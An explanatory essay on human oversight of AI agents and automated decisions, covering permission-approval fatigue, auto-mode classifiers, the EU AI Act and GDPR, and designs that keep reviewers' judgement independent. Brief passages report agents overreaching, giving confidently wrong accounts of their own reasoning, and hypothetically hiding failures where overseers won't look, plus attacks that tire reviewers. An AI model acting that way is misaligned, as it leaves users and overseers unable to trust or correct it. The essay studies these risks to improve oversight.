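*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a routine-looking request to run a setup script. Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the request was uninformative, and some involved both.

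### What developers check instead

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, conducted in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the code afterwards.

Developers often took shortcuts in that review. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary. Such summaries can be wrong, and one developer estimated that the agent gave confident but incorrect explanations of its own reasons 10% of the time.

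Developers also trusted the agent when they knew little about the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had reviewed every line but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." This developer had good reason to think the agent knew Go better, and reading the code couldn't make up for what they didn't know. Another developer, working on a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

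Agents don't always follow their plans, so a user who approves a plan still doesn't know what the agent will do. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that programming agents complied with their plans to varying degrees. They solved more problems when they did comply, so a good plan is still worth having.

The interviews show that experienced developers use these shortcuts, but they don't measure how many errors the developers miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks.

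### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic reported in an earlier account that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also tested what people do when one is dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

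The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers accept fewer interruptions. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers could have stopped them, so for most testers the approval step provided no meaningful oversight.

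The study didn't measure whether people approved because they thought Claude had better judgement. The drop over the session fits approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to requests after answering many of them. It also fits growing trust, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

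*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tired person for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose a dangerous command comes late in a long session. If the agent has asked about every action, the user has a 5% chance of rejecting the command. If a filter has referred only a few suspicious actions to her and let the rest through, she might be as alert as she was at the start and have a 17% chance of rejecting it. The filter would then need to refer only about 30% of dangerous commands to match asking about everything, because 30% of 17% is about 5%. But even if the filter referred every dangerous command, she would approve about five out of six.

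Attackers could exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Could careless approval shape the next agent?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users tire of an agent's requests and approve them without much thought. They also get less practice at the work itself, a problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants, so they become worse at spotting mistakes.

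They add that her approvals could affect how developers train later agents. If developers count approval as success, training may reward whatever gets a tired person to say yes, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Later agents would then be harder to review well, even if no developer intended this. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its overseer was unlikely to inspect might also confine its failures to those parts.

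Their paper is a position paper that draws on other people's research. The evidence that users tire and take shortcuts is fairly strong, and includes the interviews with developers, which Passi also worked on. Much of the evidence that people lose skills comes from other uses of AI and automation. The feedback loop is an inference, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". It would occur only if developers train on approvals and careless approvals favour agents that are harder to check.

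One study they cite in support, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, or to make moral judgements or take actions that didn't reflect their own values. Each of these risks was severe in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

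Sharma and colleagues found that some users told Claude "you know better than me", or asked what to do at every turn. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found at least a moderate risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. They were looking for decisions that involve personal values, so a programmer who let Claude choose every command wouldn't normally count, and the lower figure doesn't show that programmers check Claude's work carefully.

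Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with at least a moderate risk than to conversations in general. But when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, ratings were well below average. So people may reward an AI for taking over their judgement until they regret the result, which is the kind of misleading signal that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

But Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would amplify this signal, and found little sign that it would. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, to select the highest-scoring answers. This didn't reduce how often Claude took over, but it didn't increase it much either. The test used chat answers, so we don't know whether approvals of agents' actions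 would have a stronger effect.

### Less oversight, or better-placed oversight?

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does before it stops or the user interrupts), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

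Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when necessary (being "on the loop"). The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical and reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones.

The figures can't settle whether people still check. New users can stop an action by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore interrupt more without correcting more mistakes overall. They may also be giving Claude harder tasks, which need more input. Not every interruption is a correction, either. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% of cases users interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

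People also seem to be less involved in complex work. Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude estimated these figures and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

The evidence that people pay attention is better for plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users may reject a plan simply because they want something else, but that still shows they are using their own judgement. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) concentrated on planning so they would have less to supervise later. Some had several agents draft plans and used the disagreements to find gaps.

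Fewer approvals can improve oversight of what the agent is trying to do but weaken oversight of how it does it, because reviewing the plan won't stop a dangerous command that the plan never mentioned.

Users could instead write rules in advance about what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that this blocked less overreach than asking users about actions case by case. With the rules in place, 148 overreaching actions still went ahead, and users had personally approved 133 of them. Many users had written rules requiring the agent to ask for approval, then gave it when the agent asked.

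### Letting another AI decide

AI companies have begun to replace approval requests with automatic checks. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier allows or blocks risky actions. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI. The company's coding agent works freely inside a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the internet, and a second agent reviews its requests to go beyond those limits.

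Mitchell and colleagues would partly agree with this approach. They also recommend automating checks that don't need human judgement, so that people can save their attention for those that do.

Anthropic ran its classifier on the same dangerous commands as the testers:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six, so adding their review would have raised the total to only 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people may use the two modes for different work.

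One objection to auto mode is that it replaces trust in one machine with trust in another. An earlier version of the classifier, itself a Claude model, missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of these misses the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. This is a version of Meehl's broken leg, where a person has a decisive fact that the formula lacks, because the user knows what she meant. Asking her "Did you want to delete the shared copies too?" may be more useful than showing her the command.

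Anthropic doesn't show the classifier the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Developers who rely on an agent's summary lack this protection. But Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch honest mistakes and excessive initiative, so its record is weaker evidence of how well it would catch an agent pursuing its own aims.

The programmer Simon Willison distrusts AI-based defences against hidden malicious instructions because they are unpredictable, and prefers to run agents in a robust sandbox by default. A sandbox doesn't rely on anyone judging each command, but Anthropic says it takes more work to maintain because users must configure it for each new capability.

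Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' record gives little reason to expect this to work when there are dozens of requests. Someone who reviews only a few changes to a system she is responsible for might do much better, but the experiment didn't test that.

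## Can the law require more than a signature?

Most of the testers who approved Claude Code's dangerous commands had the authority to reject them. A law can give reviewers that authority and require employers to train them, but a rule that makes reviewers use their own judgement is much harder to write. The most detailed attempt is in the European Union's AI Act.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system, must choose suitable people to do so. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the design must enable those people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

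| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | On the DocBot ward |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The doctor knows that DocBot is weak on rare diseases |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that doctors tend to accept its wrong plans |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a risk score of 7 means |
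| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can replace DocBot's plan with her own |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt DocBot without interrupting treatment already under way |

An inspector can test the last two by pressing the buttons. The clause on automation bias is much weaker, because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, which does little to prevent it. When Skitka taught students about automation bias, they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the system failed to announce. The physicians in Pakistan were still misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training.

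The clause on abilities and limits could even reduce checking. If DocBot's maker truthfully tells the doctor that the system diagnoses better than she does, she understands it better but has less reason to open the scan.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Skitka's pairs made as many errors as individuals, but they worked together, so separate checks might do better. Two people who start from the system's suggested match could still make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

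The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but authority is only one of three markers of effective oversight that the legal scholar Melanie Fink finds in the Act. According to Universiteit Leiden's (2026) summary of her analysis, the other two are whether overseers understand the system and what environment they work in.

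These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably include DocBot. For medical devices and some other products, the EU can limit how the Act applies where sector rules already contain similar requirements, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

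Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So a private lender could keep using a credit-scoring system introduced in 2027 for years without Article 14 applying to it.

### When a human signature doesn't count

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

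A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities rules out a "token gesture" of this kind. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA told her what it was but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law, since SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender couldn't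 explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they don't invoke it.

This test depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. A loan officer who follows the score in almost every case draws strongly on it, whether the score is excellent or terrible. If people come to trust AI more, courts might therefore treat more decisions as automated despite the human signature, and more people would gain the protection of Article 22. But that protection includes the right to a human review, and the new reviewer may trust the score as much as the loan officer did.

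The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft from the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on the whole Digital Omnibus package in October 2026 but still had to negotiate the final text, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

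Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it lets ministers specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

The UK allows more automated decisions than the EU, with tighter limits mainly for sensitive data such as health records. The people affected can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. A British lender therefore has less reason to stage a human review, since it can usually automate the decision openly if it provides these safeguards.

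### Green's critique

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice well and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do. Requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't solve this, because it doesn't give people that ability.

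Green also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or secret algorithm by pointing out that a human has the final say. Something similar happened in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant objected to a risk score because its maker kept the method secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores at sentencing, with written warnings about their limits, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion helped justify a tool that neither the judge nor the defendant could examine.

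The first criticism is too strong if it means that people can never oversee algorithms well. Human reviewers seem to have prevented many of the false fraud accusations in Michigan, and one bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm. But most of the judges made things worse, so a legislator can't assume that a reviewer will help. The second criticism is serious even where reviewers help a little, because their presence may persuade people to accept a system that nobody should use.

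### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't prevent a failure can still take the blame for it, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In one of Elish's main examples, the crash of Air France 447, public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

A later case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver could probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road. But the US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber had failed to supervise its drivers properly or guard against complacency, a predictable result of asking someone to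 watch a car drive itself.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem by placing oversight duties on providers and deployers rather than on the individual overseer. But a hospital could still discipline the doctor who approved DocBot's plan, and a patient could sue her. Better records of her training and authority would make it easier to blame her. To judge her fairly, an investigator would have to find out what she could have known and done in the time she had.

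### What could a regulator measure?

For the AI systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office will be able to inspect premises, examine records and question staff. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, is therefore only half right to complain that nobody says how to enforce the duty to have a competent overseer. But the office does lack a clear standard to apply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

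The easiest thing to count is how often reviewers override the system, but a low rate fits both an excellent system and an absent reviewer:

| Over 1,000 cases | Excellent system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the AI | 5 | 100 |
| Share of them the reviewer overrides | 80% | 4% |
| Right answers the reviewer overrides | 0 | 0 |
| Override rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
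| Wrong answers that remain | 1 | 96 |

In the terms of the override formula, where the AI is right with probability *a* and the reviewer overrides a share *d* of its wrong answers and *f* of its right ones:

override rate = (1 − a)·d + a·f

A regulator who knows only the override rate can't tell how much each of several possible causes contributed to it. In Poland, for example, the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that employment advisers had changed fewer than one in 100 decisions made by a system for sorting job seekers. Their reasons included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

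Requiring a minimum override rate would be worse. If an AI is right 99% of the time and reviewers must override 5% of its answers, at least four of every five overrides will replace a correct answer, even if reviewers catch every error.

A very short review time can show that a reviewer did not read the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine care, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A long review time proves much less, since a reviewer can leave a case open while thinking about something else.

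A better measure is *d*, the share of known errors that reviewers catch, which an organisation can estimate by planting errors. The regulator also needs *f*, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. With both figures and the AI's accuracy, the regulator could use the override formula to work out whether the review is worthwhile.

Regulators should also find out whether organisations punish disagreement. The Polish advisers' fear of their supervisors suggests that some do. An inspector could check whether an override requires a written explanation while approval takes one click, or whether reviewers who disagree with the system more often are more likely to miss their targets and get worse appraisals. Explaining an override helps others learn from it, but if only overrides require an explanation, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve even when she thinks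 the system is wrong.

### The people around the reviewer

All these measures assume the reviewer works alone with a machine. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to each other, to its developers, and to the people their own decisions affect. Professionals develop much of their expertise by working with others, and Banks expects AI to weaken this collaboration, because someone with a confident answer on her screen has less reason to ask a colleague.

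That is a prediction, and Banks supports it mainly with research on expertise and on chatbots that flatter their users, not with measurements of oversight. But it fits the sepsis system whose alerts American doctors saw one patient at a time. A doctor can dismiss a false alert as bad luck, but five doctors who compare notes may realise that the system is unreliable. They also need a developer who will listen. And a patient may be the only person who knows that DocBot has the wrong medical history, which doesn't help if she can't reach the doctor.

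A regulator could ask whether reviewers have time to consult each other, and what happened to the last ten faults they reported. It would learn more from the answers than from an organisational chart, and neither question requires the reviewer to be better than the AI.

### Who should have to prove that oversight works?

Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, then submit its case for democratic review and approval. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system, which also holds most of the data and controls the workload of the people overseeing it. If the burden fell instead on a patient harmed by DocBot, she could hardly prove that her doctor routinely approved its plans without reading them.

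Aviation already works partly like this. EASA did not treat the lack of proof to the contrary as evidence that one pilot could safely do the work of two. The 737 MAX shows the danger of doing otherwise, since Boeing had assumed, without testing pilots in realistic conditions, that they would recognise a failure.

The hospital might have to run a trial in which doctors reviewed DocBot's plans for past patients, including some plans that were wrong. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the hospital would need to compare the trial's results with what would have happened if it had carried out DocBot's plans without review.

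Such trials would be expensive, especially for a small clinic. Providers could run them for many customers at once, but a result from a well-staffed hospital may not hold on an understaffed ward. Reviewers may also be more careful in a trial than after months of uneventful work, so the hospital would have to repeat the test. Demanding too much proof could also delay systems that help people. If Swedish screening programmes had waited for evidence that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, they would have found fewer cancers in the meantime.

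The proof required should therefore depend on how much harm the system could do and how much the organisation relies on the reviewer to prevent it. A hospital that presents its doctors as the main safeguard against DocBot's errors should have to show that the doctors catch them. If they don't, the hospital should stop counting their signatures as a safeguard and either find one that works or show that DocBot is safe enough without one.

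## Which designs keep a reviewer's judgement independent?

If a hospital's doctors miss DocBot's errors in a trial, the hospital could try changing the review process before giving up on it. It could change when the doctors see DocBot's answer, what they know about its reliability, or which cases they look at. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that doctors' watchfulness is unreliable by itself and that better design should support it.

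Researchers have tested several designs for keeping a reviewer's judgement independent. In some of the experiments, the AI performed worse than the people using it, and a design that works in that case may fail once the AI performs better than they do.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing procedures make people think before they accept advice. Doctors already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates 75% of the time.

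Some people saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately. Others had to record their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These three kinds of cognitive forcing worked about equally well.

| Share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
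| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first, known as cognitive forcing, more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did far better on those meals. It barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that people who had to think first got about 67% of meals right when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. That loss may have roughly cancelled out the gain on meals where the AI was wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have given an overall score of 75%.

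The more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, which is a problem for a company that wants satisfied users. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised their share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

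Another reason to let people answer first comes from research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were noticeably more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with an explanation from a language model.

But answering first failed in an experiment that imitated a system breaking down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The physicians read that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their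 own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every AI answer was wrong. Physicians who had answered first overrode only about half of the AI's errors in the last block, with an accuracy of 52% compared with 65% for the others.

The physicians' answers before they saw the AI's stayed about as accurate throughout, so they had not lost the ability to hear a murmur. But they became less confident in those answers, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

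That doubt was reasonable in any single case, since an AI that is right 96% of the time will usually be right when it disagrees with a physician who is right 80% of the time. But the frequency of their disagreements should have alerted her. With those accuracies, she would expect to disagree with the AI on two or three sounds in ten. Eight disagreements in ten would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 sets. Yet only 12.5% of the physicians said without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked about changes.

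The experiment has limits. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and few real systems would collapse this quickly. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, and the mismatch may have confused participants.

Even so, the first answers could be useful to the hospital. Software could track how often they differ from the AI's and raise an alarm when the rate jumps, though it would be slow to detect small changes. If DocBot fell from 99% accuracy to 95%, a doctor who is right 80% of the time would disagree with it in 23% of cases instead of 20.6%. The hospital would need a couple of thousand cases to be fairly sure of noticing the change, and would have to pay for a full human diagnosis in each one.

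### Explanations and warnings

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's explanations did not make people more accurate, although many designers had hoped explanations would help people spot an AI's mistakes. People answered hard questions in three stages. They got 37% right alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence had risen by the end. The AI alone got about 76% right.

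Warning reviewers that an AI can make mistakes takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to imagine they were clinicians and sort pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The task was easy, but the AI misclassified every sample of one type, a sixth of the total.

In the first experiment, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of these samples. Students who read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those who read neither statement misclassified 29%. Vicente and Matute suggest that developers should emphasise error rates, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

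In the second experiment, some people read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. They misclassified about 17% of the samples, compared with 30% for those who didn't read it. When the researchers repeated this in a third experiment, the figures were 32% and 35%, too close to show that the warning had helped. People who worked without any AI misclassified 4%.

The students in the first experiment knew even without a warning that the AI made mistakes. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, which was close to the truth, but they still followed its wrong answers more often than the other students did. A reviewer can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

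This AI was also worse than the people it advised, so an honest warning gave them a good reason to trust their own judgement. If a system is right 99% of the time, an honest warning would give people a good reason to trust it over themselves. Exaggerating the warning might make people check more, but they would also reject more correct answers. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

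### Reliability on the case at hand

A reviewer could make better use of information about the particular case. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge from facts such as education and working hours whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. All but one group had help from an AI that was right about 32 of the 40.

| What people saw | Average score |
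|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80% they would have got by accepting every AI answer, and reviewers rarely beat that baseline. But they found out after every decision whether they had been right, and few real reviewers do.

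The researchers produced the figure for similar people by training a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes. This model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about each person's group. A hospital that recorded what later happened to its patients could do the same for DocBot.

The figures can also mislead. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's eight mistakes came with a high confidence or accuracy figure. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, people who saw either kind of figure were better at rejecting the mistakes with low figures but more likely to follow those with high ones. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article that draws on the same study, describes the accuracy figure for similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original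 results don't support this, because the accuracy figure did only slightly less harm than the confidence score on those mistakes, and the difference was not statistically significant.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that confidence scores helped people know when to trust an AI but didn't necessarily improve their decisions. It concluded that improvement may also depend on whether people have enough knowledge that the AI lacks.

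By the override formula, a doctor who is right 80% of the time should not overrule DocBot on common infections, where it is right 99% of the time, but could improve on it for rare diseases, where it is right only 59% of the time. So if she knew DocBot's accuracy for each kind of case, she could judge when to act on her own opinion, even though DocBot is better overall. But if she is right about only half of the rare diseases, she can't learn anything from disagreeing with DocBot, and should order a test or ask a specialist because DocBot is weak there too.

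A doctor who sees a reliability figure alongside DocBot's answer can still copy that answer. The chess alerts that marked a critical moment without recommending a move avoided this problem. Similarly, in the cases where DocBot is least reliable, a hospital could hide its answer until the doctor has given hers.

### Giving people and AI separate work

Reviewers can't copy an AI's answer if they never see it. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol propose three ways to divide work between AI and radiologists. The AI could prepare the background from a patient's records and leave the radiologist to interpret the scan. The radiologist could interpret it first and let the AI draft the report. Or the AI could handle some cases alone, the radiologist could handle others, and both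 could work on the rest.

Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that a hospital could switch between these arrangements. A trauma centre, for example, might have AI analyse chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors go first when they are teaching junior colleagues. They present this as a framework for hospitals to test, and call for trials that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes.

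The evidence is indirect but encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar recommendation based on their chest X-ray experiment. The Swedish screening trial, in which an AI score decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, showed that using AI to allocate human attention can work well for patients.

Separate roles don't remove the need to trust the AI, though. If it prepares the patient's background and leaves out an earlier cancer, the radiologist will interpret the scan independently but without knowing about that cancer. And if it handles some cases alone, no reviewer will catch its errors in them.

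Someone therefore has to audit the AI's share of the work. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who wants developers to test medical AI with minimal oversight from clinicians, so that its safety doesn't depend on clinicians. Once the AI was in use, experts would spot-check it or audit random samples.

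An audit of 100 random cases is enough to reveal a serious decline. If DocBot is right 99% of the time, auditors can expect to find about one error and have a 37% chance of finding none. If its accuracy has fallen to 95%, they can expect to find about five and have less than a 1% chance of finding none. But the auditors must know the right answers, either from later tests or from patients' outcomes. If they relied on a doctor who is right 80% of the time, her mistakes would far outnumber DocBot's.

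### Planting errors

Airport security has a problem much like DocBot's, since screeners look at thousands of harmless bags and almost never see a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or explosive to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener regularly finds out whether she caught these fake threats, and the airport records her hit rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* says one purpose is to keep officers "focused and attentive".

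There is good reason to expect fake threats to help. In the experiments in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people missed more targets when only 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that there was nothing to find.

The evidence that airports' fake threats make screeners better at finding real ones is weaker, because real threats are too rare to show whether detection improves. Fake threats have proved useful mainly for measuring screeners' performance. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of them. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study that used fake threats to track attention over time and found that detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

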